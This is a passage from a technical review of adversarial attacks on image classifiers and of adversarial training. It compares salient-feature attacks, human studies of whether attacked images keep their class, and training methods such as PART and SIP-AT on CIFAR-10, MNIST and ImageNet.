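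The map-guided changes were also more conspicuous by most measures. On CIFAR-10, the average peak rose from 10.8–11.9/255 to 16.8/255. On ImageNet, LPIPS rose from about 0.042 to 0.051 and DISTS from about 0.083 to 0.103. This agrees with the cap experiment, where lower peaks came with lower perceptual distances. But two researchers worked on both studies, so this isn't independent confirmation.

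### What to report for a salient-feature attack

Anyone who publishes such an attack should report at least the following:

- **The permitted changes.** This includes any limit on the number of values, their total or their individual size, and whether "number" refers to pixels or to separate colour values.
- **Size and shape together.** The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, effective support and a top-mass share, each as a median over successful attacks. An attack that rebuilds the picture also needs these figures for the rebuilt picture without an attack.
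- **Location.** The definition of "salient", the share of the change on the most salient 10% of pixels or features, and the results with a random and an inverted map.
- **Perceptual distance.** LPIPS and DISTS, compared on pictures that all the attacks fooled, alongside human judgements of the class.
- **The need for concentration.** The success rate under progressively tighter caps, enforced during the attack and not by clipping afterwards, with enough restarts to show that a weak optimiser isn't responsible for the result.
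- **Feature manipulation.** A separate test of whether the change alters features that predict the class, for instance across an ensemble of networks, because neither size nor shape can settle that.

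## Checking that the changed image keeps its class

An attacker who changes the features that define an object can turn it into a different object, and then the classifier's new answer is correct. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by altering 20 of its 784 pixels. JSMA changed 32 pixels on average in its original experiment, enough to redraw some digits. However, it chose the pixels for their effect on the network rather than on a human reader.

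An attack's success rate can't show whether the class survived, because a redrawn digit with a new label also counts as a success.

### SCOOTER's definition and protocol

Fazlija and colleagues start from an image $x$ that has exactly one correct label, which the classifier $f$ gets right. The attacker transforms it into $x'$ without any ℓp limit on the pixels. Let $h(x)$ be the label that people most often give to $x$, and $r(x)$ their average rating of how modified it looks. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

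- **Same class:** $h(x') = h(x)$
- **Wrong answer:** $f(x') \neq h(x')$
- **Unmodified look:** $|r(x') - r(x)| \le \Delta$ for a chosen tolerance $\Delta$

Requiring a single correct label excludes many photographs. When Fazlija and colleagues removed ImageNet validation images that showed no ImageNet object or more than one, 39,394 of the 50,000 remained. One excluded photograph shows both an alp and a ski, so an attacker could change the network's answer from one to the other without causing an error.

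The human study recruited participants through Prolific, a platform for paid online research. Participants had to pass a colour-vision test and spot the modified image in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from one attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six more images served as attention checks. 346 people completed the study, with 50 to 74 per attack. The attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so small pixel changes were unlikely to fool it.

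To check that attacked images look real, Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test called TOST (two one-sided tests), because failing to find a difference with an ordinary significance test doesn't prove that there is none. TOST assumes that the mean ratings of real and attacked images differ by more than 0.2 points, and an attack passes only if the data reject this in both directions. The 0.2 comes from simulations with random groups of 50 participants, in which the mean rating of the real photographs strayed by up to about that much.

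| Attack | Fooled the network | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv (colour) | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv (colour) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF (colour) | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

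All six attacks failed the test, and even the smallest gap was more than five times the tolerance. The attack that fooled the network most often, NCF, was also the easiest for people to spot.

However, the participants rated only how modified each image looked and were not asked what it showed, so the study did not test whether the images kept their class. The human study of D²B has the same gap. An image can look real and still have the wrong class, for example if a convincing frog has replaced a lizard. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's images as new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals, so some of its successful attacks may have changed the class. For training, keeping the class matters more than looking unmodified, since a lizard with unnatural red patches is still a valid example of the label "lizard".

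Cheaper substitutes for human raters did not work reliably. A study with human raters cost about £215 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rate the images. It flagged 89% to 95% of the images from four attacks but only 29% of AdvPP's. They also compared the human ratings with 15 automatic measures, including LPIPS, and the highest correlation for any attack was 0.46.

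### Sensitivity and invariance

Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. A classifier is too sensitive if its answer changes when the class has not, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the class has changed. If $\mathcal{O}(x)$ is the label a person would give, an invariance-based adversarial example $x^*$ satisfies

$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x), \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

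and still shows a recognisable class, so a grey square does not qualify.

Norm-ball training teaches the classifier to give the same answer throughout the ball. If the ball contains an image of another class, that answer is wrong for that image. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple is a change of size 19 in ℓ2, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A classifier that labels the goldfinch correctly and gives the same answer after every change of size 19 will label the pineapple a goldfinch. A classifier trained with a smaller $\varepsilon$ may still change its answer when harmless noise takes the image outside the ball, so no single $\varepsilon$ is guaranteed to prevent both errors.

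A better distance measure would help, but a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Tramèr and colleagues prove this for any measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Anyone with such a measure could label a new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest labelled image. The proof applies to more than pixel distances, so limiting how much a network's activations or a diffusion model's latent can change doesn't avoid the problem.

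### Redrawn digits and robust networks

To test the argument, Tramèr and colleagues took 100 MNIST test digits and, for each one, looked for the closest training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then moved each test digit towards its match, keeping the change within a fixed limit. For the ℓ0 version, they copied only the parts of the difference that seemed necessary. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

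Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unmodified digits. A change succeeded if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new class.

| Permitted change | Class changed, by algorithm | Class changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (ℓ0) | 55% | not reported |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel (ℓ∞) | 21% | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel (ℓ∞) | 37% | 88% |

The successful ℓ0 changes affected about 26 pixels on average, or 3.3% of the image. The next table shows how often several networks gave the new label when people had switched to it.

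| Network | Few pixels | ℓ∞ 0.3 | ℓ∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| PGD training, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| PGD training, ℓ2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Defence against ℓ0 changes | 38% | 19% | 27% |

The defended networks all did worse than the ordinary one. The 0.3 column is based on few images, because the algorithm rarely changed the class under that limit, and the ordinary network also missed two thirds of those changes. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with increasing values of $\varepsilon$, and the networks agreed with people less often as $\varepsilon$ grew. The gap was smaller in an earlier version of the experiment, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), with 38% for the ℓ0 defence and 54% for the ordinary network.

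Mathematical certificates of robustness can't check whether a changed image keeps its class, because they assume that the original label still applies. One network has a correct proof that its accuracy on test digits stays at 87% or more for any changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 algorithm-made images with that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched the ones people chose only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, they matched 12% of the time.

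A network can ignore changes that define the class and still score well on ordinary test digits. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that this happens because a cleaned-up dataset contains "overly robust" features. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels helps to predict an 8, even after large changes to the image, but it presumably isn't a good sign of an 8 in general. Such a feature is useful and robust under the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, which don't require it to have anything to do with what makes a digit an 8. Adding small rotations and shifts during training reduced the problem, but networks trained on large changes still did worse than an undefended one.

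MNIST digits are unusually simple and easy to redraw, but there is some evidence that attacks can change the class of photographs too. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack under the usual limit of 8/255. From a small human study, they estimate that the original label no longer fit about 10% of the attacked images. That network was adversarially trained, and they cite earlier work by Gaziv and colleagues showing that changes made to fool such networks also fool people more easily. The problem may therefore grow during adversarial training, as the network becomes more robust and the attack has to make more convincing changes.

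### Training with labels that no longer apply

Adversarial training keeps the original label, so if the attack has turned a 3 into a 5, the network learns to classify that 5 as a 3 and to ignore the strokes that distinguish the two digits. The attack may even tend to produce such images, because the loss for the original label is high when the network correctly recognises the 5.

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) measured how the labels given to altered images affect the trained network. They used Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm to make 500 altered digits and continued training an MNIST network on them, with either the starting images' labels or labels chosen by ten people. They then tested the network on clean digits, on PGD examples with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, and on digits that Tramèr and colleagues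 had redrawn by hand.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Redrawn digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary, then altered digits with old labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Ordinary, then altered digits with human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| PGD examples only | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD examples and human-labelled digits together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

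With the old labels, clean accuracy fell below the 10% expected from guessing. The same algorithm produced the altered digits in both cases, so the labels probably explain most of the difference. However, this part of the training used only altered digits, an extreme case. A few wrong labels among thousands of correct ones would do less damage. The two robustness tests used only 100 images each, and the results fluctuated during training.

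Correct labels reduced the trade-off but didn't remove it. Compared with PGD training alone, training on both kinds of example raised accuracy on redrawn digits from 57.9% to 71.0% but lowered accuracy under PGD by about ten points.

A label can also become less accurate without becoming wrong. Suppose 95% of people would call a picture a cat before the attack and 60% would afterwards. "Cat" is still the best label, but training assigns it the same certainty in both cases. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) calls this mismatch implicit label noise and proves that it sets a lower limit on label noise in the training set. By this argument, checking only whether the majority label changes misses part of the problem.

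*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan, 2022) addresses the case where some attacked images keep their class and others don't, as on CIFAR-10 with a size limit of 16/255. Its training method tries to align the network's predictions with human judgement instead of always enforcing the original label. The paper reports better results than earlier defences at 8/255 and 16/255, but its attacks still have a fixed size limit.

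### Practical checks

The most direct check is to ask people what a sample of the attacked images shows. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues did this in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) for an attack that changes the activations inside an image generator, with no limit on how much the pixels change. Five people voted on the class of each image before and after the attack. The first vote was useful because it rejected more than a quarter of the generator's images (about 53 of 192 per experiment).

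Having people check a sample of images works better for evaluating a finished attack than for training. If they find no errors among 100 images, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. A hundred passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images produce five million attacked images, so that rate would mean 150,000 wrong labels. The sample also goes out of date, because the attack adapts to the network as training continues.

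Limiting the region or the number of pixels that may change takes little enough compute to apply at every training step. But changing about 26 well-chosen pixels can change the class of a digit, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that a small change can hide a small object completely. An attack on salient features makes this problem worse because it concentrates on the parts that identify the object. Changing only the background leaves the object intact, and in Dai and colleagues' experiment this was usually enough to fool the network. Training on those images would teach the network to cope with changed backgrounds but might do little for changes to the object itself. Dunn and colleagues mention limiting the size of the internal change as an alternative to human labels, but any such limit either lets through some images whose class has changed or rejects some valid ones.

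Either people or a second network can decide which examples are doubtful and should be discarded. People can label each example and discard those they disagree on, but this takes as much labelling work as before. A second network takes less work but makes mistakes. If it was trained normally, the attack may fool it too, causing it to discard valid examples. If it was adversarially trained, it may miss changes of class. The PGD-trained network in Tramèr and colleagues' experiment recognised none of the new digits at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Discarding also removes the examples closest to the boundary between two classes, which are probably among the most useful for training when their labels are right.

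## Training a classifier on salient-feature attacks

In ordinary adversarial training, the attack may change every pixel by the same small amount. A salient-feature attack also has to select where to make its changes. The best places depend on the network, which changes with every update, so the attack has to keep searching for them.

### The training loop

1. Choose the attack and the changes it may make. A cap on the number of changed values, a region of the image or a range for each activation takes the place of $\varepsilon$. Speed matters, because the attack runs on every image in every pass through the training set. At the speeds that Gao and colleagues measured for eight changed pixels, attacking all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once takes about ten minutes with JSMA and 17 seconds with FastJSMA. If the limit is too generous, the attack changes the true class and the image ends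 up with a wrong label.

2. Find the salient pixels or features, and find them again as the network changes. A new map before every change is the most accurate option, but it needs new gradients each time. Keeping one map for several passes costs very little, but the map goes out of date. Maps from a barely trained network are also close to random, so it makes sense to start with ordinary adversarial training and introduce the map later.

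3. Create the attacked images. More attack steps give harder examples, but each step costs about as much as an ordinary training update, so a ten-step attack makes training roughly eleven times as slow. JSMA saves time by stopping as soon as the label flips, but the network may learn to classify such images by moving its decision boundary only slightly.

4. Mix the attacked images with clean ones. Clean images cost little and help to preserve clean accuracy, but too many of them dilute the attack. A sparse attack may also leave conspicuous specks. The network could learn to treat speckled images as a special case, which would not help against an attack that looks different.

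5. Update the parameters, using the true labels. This costs one ordinary training step. The main danger is that the loss falls because the attack has stopped working, and not because the network has become robust.

6. Select a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the network from some point in training. Robust accuracy on new images can fall late in training while the training loss keeps improving, so the last copy may not be the best. The choice requires separate validation images and, ideally, a stronger attack than the one used in training, which makes it expensive. Selecting with the training attack favours a network that has adapted only to that attack.

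The danger in step 5 is greater when the attack relies on a saliency map. The loss falls if the network learns to classify correctly despite changes to its influential pixels, but also if the map starts identifying the wrong pixels. Defensive distillation had the second effect on softmax-based JSMA. Training on a map-based attack could unintentionally do the same, and the network's robust accuracy under that attack would then be misleadingly high.

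To check for this problem, the tester can also run attacks that choose the pixels with another network's map, choose them at random, or use a gradient-free method such as Square Attack. If any of these works better than the attack using the network's own map under the same limits, training has probably broken the map and left the network vulnerable.

### Adding JSMA images to the training set

Combey and colleagues trained LeNet-5 networks on MNIST with adversarial images from JSMA and from their weighted and Taylor variants of it. For each attack, they made 2,000 adversarial images per class and trained a new network on these 20,000 images and the 60,000 original training digits. The three new networks had an accuracy of about 99.3% on the clean test digits, compared with 99.49% for the original network.

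They then repeated their earlier attacks on each new network, with nine target classes per digit and the same cap of 112 pixels. These are the attacks' success rates, so lower is better for the defender.

| Training set | JSMA | Weighted JSMA | Taylor JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original digits only | 87.3% | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| With JSMA images | 77.9% | 84.8% | 85.1% |
| With weighted JSMA images | 77.6% | 90.1% | 92.0% |
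| With Taylor JSMA images | 76.4% | 86.2% | 87.4% |

Successful attacks also changed 52 to 56 pixels on average, up from 36 to 45, and Taylor JSMA no longer needed noticeably fewer pixels than the other attacks.

The networks were still far from robust. Only 14.9% of Taylor JSMA's attempts failed even on the network that resisted it best. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all nine attempts fail, so robust accuracy against that attack was at most about 15% of the correctly classified digits, and probably much lower. Training on the stronger attacks didn't help more. Both variants succeeded least often against the network trained on plain JSMA images, although this may be chance, since there was only one network per attack.

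One likely reason for the modest gain is that Combey and colleagues made the adversarial images once and never updated them to target the new network's remaining weaknesses as it trained. This is closer to adding unusual examples to a dataset than to adversarial training. The 112-pixel cap is also high enough to redraw some digits, so a few of the added labels may have been wrong.

### Saliency maps as a cheap stand-in

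Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, tried to replace the attack with a ready-made saliency map to save computation. They noticed that PGD's changes look random early in training and later concentrate on the pixels that distinguish the classes. If the network is roughly linear around an image, lowering the true class's logit means moving the image against that logit's gradient, and a map of that gradient is a saliency map.

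Their method, saliency-based adversarial training (SAT), imitates both observations. In training pass $t$, it sets each value of the perturbation to

$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{with probability } \alpha^t \\ -s_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $z_i$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$ and $s_i$ is the map's value. The network trains on $x + \varepsilon_0\delta$, with $\varepsilon_0 = 8/255$. Mangla and colleagues chose $\alpha$ so that 60% of the values are still random after ten passes and fewer than 1% after a hundred.

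The map can come from a second network, called the teacher, or from an annotation such as a box around the object. With a box, $s_i$ is $+1$ inside and $-1$ outside, so once the random part has faded, the method darkens everything in the box by 8/255 and brightens everything else by the same amount. The experiment tests whether a map can replace an attack. Because these changes are dense and bounded, it does not test what happens when a network trains on large, concentrated changes.

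The classifiers were ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against five-step PGD attacks. The saliency maps in this table come from the gradients of a smaller ResNet-10 teacher, cleaned up with guided backpropagation.

| Training | Accuracy at 1/255 | Accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.7% | 0.3% |
| Random noise | 61.2% | 2.6% |
| SAT, ordinary teacher | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| SAT, adversarially trained teacher | 63.3% | 3.7% |
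| PGD | 77.9% | 61.2% |
| PGD and random noise | 82.2% | 55.0% |
| PGD and SAT | 80.7% | 62.5% |

On its own, SAT was only slightly better than random noise, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) had already described as a very inefficient defence. With maps from an ordinary teacher, it did worse than no defence. The main tables don't report clean accuracy, so they don't show how much, if at all, it fell in exchange for the small gains.

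SAT did protect networks against its own attack. On CIFAR-100, a network trained with box-shaped maps kept 63.9% accuracy when Mangla and colleagues attacked it with saliency maps at 4/255, and 63.7% at 16/255. Under PGD at 4/255, its accuracy was 4.0%. A PGD-trained network scored 44.0% under the saliency attack at 4/255 and 31.0% under PGD at the same size. The SAT network had apparently learned to ignore one kind of pattern, and testing with only the saliency attack would have made it look more robust than the PGD-trained network.

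The change is easy to learn when the map is fixed. Mangla and colleagues found that without the random part, training amounts to using a shifted copy of each image, and the network becomes less robust. Their more useful result, in the last row of the table, came from randomly giving each input either a PGD change or a SAT change. This took about 50% to 70% as long as training with PGD alone, not counting the time to make the maps, and accuracy was slightly higher.

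### Large changes in the background

The dual-perturbation attack allows large changes but keeps them away from the object. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, divide each image into a foreground, where people tend to look, and a background, which gets a much larger limit. Here "salient" describes human attention and not the network's sensitivity. If $F$ and $B$ are masks for the two regions, the attacker solves

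$$\max_\delta\ L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \lambda S(x+\delta) \quad \text{with } \|\delta \odot F\|_p \le \varepsilon_F,\ \ \|\delta \odot B\|_p \le \varepsilon_B$$

The score $S$ is the share of human gaze that the model DeepGaze II predicts will fall on the foreground. A larger $\lambda$ discourages changes that draw attention to the background. The masks come from the same gaze predictions or from a program that outlines the object.

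Separating the foreground from the background helps with the label problem. In one of the paper's examples, changes of up to 40/255 to the background leave a photograph of bears recognisable, while changes of the same size to the foreground make the subject ambiguous.

For the defence, Tong and colleagues replaced PGD with this attack. In their main experiment, they trained a ResNet-34 for 20 passes over ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with 50 attack steps per image. The ℓ2 limit was 2 for the foreground and 20 for the background. If each region covers half of a 224 by 224 photograph and the changes are spread evenly, that is about 2/255 per value in the foreground and 19/255 in the background. But the limit applies to a whole region, so the attack could instead move up to 400 background values across their full range.

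Training used $\lambda = 0$, so the training images didn't have to look unsuspicious. The trained classifier doesn't need the masks to label a new image. This is an advantage over defences that remove or blur the background, because an attacker can target the program those defences use to find the background.

Tong and colleagues report that their classifiers resist dual-perturbation attacks better than existing defences and resist PGD about equally well, with a relatively small loss of clean accuracy. The network started from weights trained on all of ImageNet, which probably helped its clean accuracy on a subset of ImageNet. The result suggests that a network can learn to withstand large changes to part of an image. Those changes were in the background, so it is weaker evidence that a network can withstand large changes to the features that identify the object.

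### PART: attacking influential pixels harder

Pixel-reweighted adversarial training (PART) is closer to a salient-feature attack because it gives the influential pixels the larger limit. In *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) first tested whether the location of the changes matters. They split CIFAR-10 images into quarters and adversarially trained two networks, each with a limit of 6/255 in one quarter and 12/255 in the other three. The network with the lower limit in the bottom right reached 76.77% clean accuracy and 46.75% under PGD, while the one with the lower limit in the top left reached 78.00% and 47.69%.

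PART replaces the quarters with a Grad-CAM map of the network in training. Each pixel gets a weight $\omega_i$, scaled so that the highlighted regions have weights above 1, and the attack multiplies the perturbation by a mask:

$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \omega_i > 1 \\ \varepsilon^{low}/\varepsilon & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The usual settings are $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $\varepsilon^{low} = 7/255$, so influential pixels can change by only 1/255 more than the others. (The pseudocode in the appendix assigns the lower limit to the influential pixels instead. Anyone who reproduces the method should follow the main text or check the published code.)

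Training takes 80 passes through the data. The first 20 use ordinary adversarial training, because an untrained network gives a poor map. After that, the map changes after every pass or every ten passes. The next table gives the results against AutoAttack at 8/255 when the map changes after every pass. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

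| Dataset and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.6% | 41.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PART | 83.4% | 41.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 78.2% | 45.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PART with TRADES | 79.4% | 46.0% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | PGD | 91.1% | 45.5% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | PART | 93.1% | 45.7% |
| TinyImageNet, WideResNet | PGD | 43.5% | 10.5% |
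| TinyImageNet, WideResNet | PART | 44.9% | 10.8% |

Clean accuracy rose by one or two percentage points, while robust accuracy hardly changed except when PART used TRADES. Updating the map only after every ten passes raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 a little further, to 83.8%, and lowered robust accuracy to 41.4%. Reducing $\varepsilon^{low}$ had a similar effect, probably because an outdated map and a lower limit both weaken the training attack.

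Zhang and colleagues also checked whether PART had merely made the gradients useless to an attacker. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy was 76.3% after one PGD step and 43.7% after twenty. Attacks made on another network left accuracy at 59.2%, so attacks using the network's own gradients were stronger. With no limit except the valid pixel range, accuracy fell to zero. These results don't suggest that attacks failed because the gradients were useless.

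A further test used an attack that could change influential pixels by up to 12/255 and the rest by up to 8/255. Under 20 steps of this attack, accuracy was 37.7% for both PGD training and PART. Combining PART with TRADES gave 44.0%, compared with 43.4% for TRADES alone. PART therefore gave almost no extra protection against an attack concentrated on influential pixels, possibly because its training attacks could change those pixels by only 1/255 more than the rest.

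### SIP-AT: leaving salient pixels alone

Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training (SIP-AT) does the opposite and sets the perturbation limit on salient pixels to zero. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, argue that ordinary adversarial training erases fragile but useful features. They hope that protecting the salient regions lets the network keep some of those features.

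Their automatic map comes from a second, adversarially trained network. They rank the input values by the size of their slopes and mark the smallest set that accounts for at least half of the total. If the slopes followed a normal distribution, this would be about a quarter of the values. They then run the usual PGD attack on the network in training and multiply the perturbation by $1 - M$, where $M$ is 1 for the marked values and 0 elsewhere. The map stays fixed during training. For CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, they also use hand-drawn masks of the birds.

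Redgrave and Czajka compared SIP-AT with PGD training, their own runs of PART, and friendly adversarial training (FAT), which uses the mildest adversarial examples that still fool the network. SIP-AT used automatic maps in every row of the table. The test attacks could change any pixel. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Dataset and network | PGD training | FAT | PART | SIP-AT |
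|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 74.4% / 28.4% | 79.5% / 23.0% | 80.0% / 34.9% | 82.3% / 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 83.9% / 45.5% | 83.5% / 24.2% | 78.5% / 33.8% | 86.1% / 36.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 54.0% / 14.8% | 58.3% / 11.7% | 52.9% / 14.5% | 59.0% / 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 57.4% / 17.2% | 63.0% / 15.5% | 51.8% / 14.8% | 63.9% / 13.0% |
| CUB, ResNet-50 | 34.6% / 4.6% | 53.2% / 5.6% | 46.7% / 4.2% | 57.2% / 1.6% |

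SIP-AT had the highest clean accuracy of the adversarially trained networks in every row. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 was higher than that of PGD training only for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With the larger WideResNet on CIFAR-10, it was nine points lower, so the claim that SIP-AT keeps a comparable level of robustness does not hold there. On that network, SIP-AT had higher robust accuracy than PGD training at 1/255 (81.3% to 80.1%), about the same at 2/255, and lower at 4/255 (63.0% to 66.3%).

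Redgrave and Czajka argue that small attacks matter more because people miss them. They showed bird photographs to 330 participants, who almost always failed to notice changes of 1/255 but spotted more than 80% of those at 8/255. The argument is reasonable for a system in which someone looks at the images, but weaker for an automatic one, where an attacker can use the larger change without anyone seeing it.

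The choice of map also affected accuracy. On the bird photographs, ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 52.3% with human masks and 57.2% with automatic maps. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 5.0% with human masks and 1.6% with automatic maps. The automatic maps included objects outside the bird, such as a feeder that often appears with hummingbirds. The two kinds of map probably differ in how much of the attack they remove as well as where they remove it, so the difference in accuracy may not be due to location alone.

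### Why opposite designs report similar benefits

PART concentrates the attack on salient pixels and SIP-AT keeps it away from them, yet both report a better balance of accuracy and robustness. This may be because both weaken the training attack. The loss function used earlier to compare norms, with slopes of 4, 2, 1 and 1, illustrates this. If only the first value is salient, the strongest permitted attacks are as follows, with all amounts in units of 1/255.

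| Training attack | Change to each value | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 64 |
| PART | 8, 7, 7, 7 | 60 |
| SIP-AT | 0, 8, 8, 8 | 32 |
| PGD, 4/255 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 32 |

In a linear model, PART's usual settings remove at most an eighth of the attack's effect. SIP-AT's automatic map removes at least half by construction, if the network's slopes match those of the network that supplied the map. Real networks are not linear and the slopes will differ, but SIP-AT with a limit of 8/255 may still act much like ordinary adversarial training with 4/255. That would raise clean accuracy, slightly improve robustness to the smallest attacks and reduce it against larger ones, as happened with WideResNet on CIFAR-10.

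FAT provides some evidence for this explanation, because it weakens the attack without using saliency. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, its results nearly matched SIP-AT's at every attack size. On the bird photographs, FAT did slightly better than SIP-AT with human masks, both on clean images and under attack. On CIFAR-10, however, SIP-AT was far more robust than FAT at 8/255, so a milder attack does not fully explain SIP-AT's results.

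Neither comparison includes the most useful control, which is PGD training with a uniformly smaller limit. PART's main ablations vary the lower limit, the attack and the mapping method, but don't include a random map. Zhang and colleagues found that three versions of class activation mapping gave nearly the same results. The three maps may have highlighted the same regions, or the exact location may not matter much. Shirian and Vadaei's results with random maps show why a random-map control is necessary. The experiment with quarters isolates the effect of location better, because it moved the lower limit without changing the total. It suggests that location can make a difference of about one percentage point, although a fixed quarter of the picture is only a crude guide to what is salient.

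The two studies' baselines differ by more than most of the reported gains. Both studies trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at 8/255 and tested it with AutoAttack at the same limit. Zhang and colleagues obtained 82.6% clean and 41.6% robust accuracy, while Redgrave and Czajka obtained 74.4% and 28.4%. SIP-AT's result for this network, 82.3% and 35.1%, is lower on both measures than Zhang and colleagues' ordinary adversarial training. The studies used different batch sizes and numbers of passes, and Redgrave and Czajka set aside a tenth of the training images for validation, but it isn't clear which difference caused the gap.

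PART's results varied in the same way. In Redgrave and Czajka's runs on CIFAR-10, PART improved the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 by 6.5 points and reduced that of WideResNet by 11.7. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiment with ResNet-18, the difference was 0.1 points. A change of 1/255 in some of the limits seems unlikely to cause either of the larger differences, which probably have more to do with the training setup than with the choice of pixels.

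The test attack explains less of the disagreement, since both studies used AutoAttack and let it change the whole image. However, Zhang and colleagues reported AutoAttack results only at a limit of 8/255, where SIP-AT is weakest, while Redgrave and Czajka also tested smaller limits, where SIP-AT does best.

The definitions of salience differ too. PART marks broad regions that support the current network's answer and updates them during training. SIP-AT's automatic map marks individual values with large gradients in another network and does not change during training. A pixel can be salient under one definition and not the other, so the two methods are not exact opposites. A fair test would use the same map and training attack strength throughout, and compare giving the salient pixels more of the perturbation budget, giving them less, and distributing it at random.

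### Training on strongly activated features

No well-known study seems to have trained a classifier on an attack that changes only strongly activated features and does not limit the size of the pixel changes, although someone may have tried it under another name. The CAMERAS objective and D²B are close to this kind of attack, but Jalwana and colleagues present the CAMERAS objective as a way to strengthen attacks, not as a training method, and D²B's published results are also about the attack.

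Such a study would have to solve a problem found in early attempts to perturb hidden layers during training. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that networks whose activations had no upper limit responded by making those activations very large. A change of 1 matters far less to an activation of 200 than to an activation of 2, so the network can shrink the attack's effect without learning anything more useful about the image. The paper therefore recommends perturbing the original input in most cases, although perturbations that rotate the hidden layer avoid the problem.

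Limits that scale with the activations, like those of the feature space attack and D²B, might also avoid it. But if D²B's limits were computed from the network being trained, they would need regular updates. Computing them from a separate, fixed network would avoid this, but the features that activate strongly in that network might not be the ones the new classifier uses.

For now, Combey and colleagues' JSMA experiment is the closest substitute for training on large changes to influential pixels, although it used a fixed set of images and a simple dataset. PART comes closest to training on a salient set that changes with the network, but its pixel changes are small. Kumari and colleagues' latent method, a comparison method in the D²B work, comes closest to training on internal features, but it limits how far the activations can move. None of the three shows how a network would change if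 it were trained repeatedly on large, newly computed changes to its own strongest features.

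## What the trained classifier relies on

Adversarial training raises the loss for relying on any feature the training attack can spoil, so the network learns to rely on that feature less. If the attack can only make large changes to a few salient features, the network can lower its loss by relying more on the features the attack leaves alone. These may include faint patterns spread over the whole image. Like the earlier made-up sum of 1,024 pixels, such patterns predict the class well and withstand a change to one pixel, but fail when every pixel changes slightly. Training on salient-feature attacks could therefore produce a classifier that resists those attacks and does well on clean images but still fails under small dense changes.

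### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness*, built a model in which this kind of trade can be calculated. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has $d + 1$ values:

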